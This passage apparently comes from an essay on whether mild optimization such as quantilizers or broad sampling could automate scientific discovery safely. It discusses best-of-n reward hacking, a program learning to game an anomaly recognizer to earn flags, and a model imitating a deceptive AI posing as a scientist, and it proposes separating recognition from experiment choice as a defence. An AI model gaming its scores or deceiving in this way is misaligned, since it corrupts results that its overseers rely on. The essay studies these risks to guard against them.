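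The best reply is that the sampling program doesn't have to invent the tools. People can build them, as they do now, and once researchers are using a new telescope, pointing it at the sky becomes an ordinary action that can be added to the program's base distribution. But this makes the plan less ambitious, because the program can then only make better use of the instruments people build. Someone still has to decide which instruments to build, and may have to search hard for a good design.

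A program could instead redefine ordinary research using its own best results. Another reply to Jermyn suggests something like this, where a model keeps producing the work of a "pretty good" biologist while the standard for "pretty good" gradually rises. Jermyn doubts that gradual change makes this safe. If each update keeps the top 10%, an action could become a million times as likely after six updates. The quantilizer's limit would still apply to each update but would give little protection over the whole series.

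Even without updates, the program only imitates the trusted source. Jermyn worries that a language model asked to imitate a good scientist may sometimes imitate something else, such as a deceptive AI posing as one. If that happened once in a million samples, a person who asked for a single plan would almost certainly not see it, but a laboratory that ran a million experiments would have about a 63% chance of encountering it.

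### Selecting for surprise

In an online conversation in late 2021 between the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ngo described two ways scientific discovery might work. In the first, discovery takes effort, and scientists choose and test hypotheses with a goal in mind. In the second, it depends on flashes of insight from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the consequences of those insights. If the second picture is right, a machine might recognize discoveries without pursuing goals in the world.

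Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the first picture is true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were "looking in nonrandom places", guided either by a plan or by intuition trained on past successes and failures.

His own comparison with walking suggests an answer. Adults don't plan each step, because they learned to walk by falling over as babies. A recognizer might similarly learn from many old experiments and then judge new results without searching for anything. Training it would take a lot of optimization, but it wouldn't necessarily pursue a goal when someone used it. Bell learned to pick out the scruff in much this way, without a theory of pulsars.

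A more practical objection is that selecting for surprise also selects errors. Suppose the million experiments contain ten real anomalies and 10,000 faults, and both have similar surprise scores. The most surprising result then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If faults can produce larger deviations than new phenomena, the chance is even lower.

In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. As *n* grows, the chosen answer is more likely to have a score that overstates its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

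To demonstrate this, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the scores so that, among the top-scoring answers, a higher score meant a worse answer. As *n* grew, the true quality of the selected answer rose at first, then fell. Even when the scores were wrong for only the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection method produced answers about 10% better than best-of-*n* from around *n* = 50. This small flaw matters because the highest-scoring of ten answers has a 40% chance of coming from that top 5%, and the highest-scoring of 50 has a 92% chance.

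One remedy is to draw many samples but select less strongly among them. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose choosing at random from the top 1/*M* of the answers. With *M* = 20, the program picks one of the best 50 out of 1,000 answers, or one of the best 5,000 out of 100,000, so more sampling doesn't make its choices more extreme. The harm from a flawed score then depends on *M* instead of growing with the number of answers.

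This rule has the same form as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum where many AI safety researchers post, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sriraman and Block's version is easy to run, though someone still has to choose *M*.

Neither result transfers easily to scientific anomalies. Khalaf and colleagues need some examples whose true quality is known to find the right amount of selection, but the value of a new anomaly may not be clear for years. Sriraman and Block measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. Rare outcomes hardly affect that measure, however good or bad they are, so a method could score well while missing every major discovery. A laboratory could still copy their basic idea by checking a random sample of all flagged results instead of only the most surprising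 ones.

Manipulation of the recognizer is a more serious danger than accidental error. If a program runs the experiments and is rewarded whenever the recognizer flags something, the reward encourages it to produce flags, even false ones. At the Parkes radio telescope, opening the door of a running microwave oven produced signals that resembled fast radio bursts, so a program rewarded for flagged signals could have learned to open the door.

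The same concern applies to a recognizer that chooses the next experiment, as AutoDiscovery does when it searches for surprises. If it keeps the most surprising 1% of options in each of four rounds, a particular sequence of choices can become 100 million times as likely as by chance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem in systems that are penalized for departing from the base distribution. The effect of a flawed score grows exponentially as the penalty gets smaller.

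The best defence is to keep recognizing anomalies separate from choosing experiments. The recognizer flags results but doesn't influence which experiments come next, and these are still drawn from the base distribution. Each flag leads to a short, fixed list of ordinary checks, such as repeating the experiment, changing the instrument and removing the suspected cause. A person then decides whether to investigate further. Under these rules, the recognizer need not be a strong optimizer.

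Separation also makes the laboratory slower to learn. The Princeton chemists found their new reaction after they gave up on metal catalysts and turned to light. A program limited to a fixed distribution can't change direction like that. If people make these decisions instead, the plan depends on their judgement and the time they have.

The laboratory would also find it hard to measure how much the recognizer misses. In the starting example, five real anomalies remain among the about 990,000 results it didn't flag. Checking 1,000 of those at random would have only a 0.5% chance of finding one. Planting known anomalies in the data would be more informative, but it would show only how well the recognizer finds the kinds that someone thought to plant.

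### Tinkering and theory

The improvements in penicillin's yield support the idea that ordinary steps can develop a discovery, but many mild steps can add up to strong optimization. A quantilizer's limit of 1/*q* applies to one choice, and over several choices the factors multiply. In the earlier example of three rounds of 1,000 moulds, a particular line of moulds can therefore become up to a billion times as likely as under random choice. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

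Strong selection is much less dangerous when the score is hard to exploit. A mould that made some other poison might have passed the penicillin researchers' dilution test, but chemists would have noticed the difference when they purified the product. A mould also can't tamper with the laboratory's records or persuade anyone to release it. Selecting a plan written by a capable AI system is riskier, because the plan may affect the people and instruments that judge it.

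So development can sometimes include strong optimization without much danger, but this is a weaker claim than that it needs only mild optimization. A laboratory would have to decide for each project whether the score is trustworthy enough to select on repeatedly.

Some discoveries also seem to need more than trial and error. Ngo said people could get better spears and ploughs by tinkering but would never have got relativity that way. Yudkowsky thinks science consists of many shallow and medium steps and an occasional very deep one, and that it doesn't work if any are missing. His examples of deep steps include abandoning the generalizations behind earlier answers and inventing new ways to represent a question.

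He went further and claimed that steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engines, developed by tinkering, were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. James Watt's measurements of heat did help him make much more efficient engines in the 1760s.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky considered whether a machine could do science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He thought it very unlikely but couldn't rule it out. He was talking about systems like GPT-3. More recent models have worked out many of the hidden rules in Rowstron and Chadha's invented worlds, which is some evidence against his expectation, although it doesn't show how deeply the models reasoned.

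The claim about ordinary development is therefore most convincing for drugs, materials and chemical reactions, where researchers can make many variants and measure each one, and least convincing for new theories. The excess noise at Bell Labs became important because physicists at Princeton already had a theory of the early universe, which further work on the antenna would not have produced.

### Waiting while rivals search harder

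A laboratory that relies on broad sampling may wait a long time for a discovery. If it takes ten years on average and a rival that searches harder takes two, and both have a constant chance of success each year, the broad-sampling laboratory has only a one in six chance of getting there first. Even without a rival, delay harms people who need a new drug.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the objection that competitors will undercut any company that pays for expensive safety measures. It proposes using those measures only for tasks that could cause a catastrophe, which make up less than 1% of the total. If safe methods cost 50 times as much but a company used them for only 1% of its work, its total costs would rise by about 49%, which it could probably survive more easily than a 50-fold increase.

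This approach helps a company that does many kinds of work, but it may not help much with scientific breakthroughs. If the dangerous 1% is the research that decides who wins, a company that is slow at it will still lose. The approach also requires someone to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, which is hard when the aim is to find something unexpected.

Searching harder doesn't always produce faster progress. When a score is flawed, selecting too strongly for it can make the real results worse, as Khalaf and colleagues found. A rival laboratory that searches harder might therefore spend its time on artefacts that only look impressive. But this protects a more careful laboratory only where results are hard to check. Where a score is accurate and easy to measure, as it was for penicillin yields, the rival has a real advantage.

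Rivals could also agree to slow down together. Carl Shulman, who joined Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, pointed out that the biological weapons treaty had no verification provisions, while nuclear and chemical weapons treaties had provisions that worked. Ngo expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. An agreement to avoid strong optimization would be especially hard to verify, since an inspector would need to know how a program chose its experiments as well as which ones it ran.

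Waiting is hardest to defend when a laboratory needs a particular discovery by a deadline. Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly concerned with pivotal acts, actions drastic enough to end the period in which someone might build a catastrophic AI system. Yudkowsky's main example of the science such an act might require was advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build machines molecule by molecule. Broad sampling can't be aimed at a particular discovery like this. If one in 100 recognized anomalies were relevant to nanotechnology, the million experiments described above would yield 0.05 relevant anomalies on average, so the laboratory would need about 20 million experiments to expect one.

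Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, thought much of the disagreement depended on how easily people could end the dangerous period through politics or less powerful AI. If they can, a laboratory may have time to wait for whatever ordinary research turns up. Otherwise, it would need a specific breakthrough soon, and broad sampling would be a poor way to get one.
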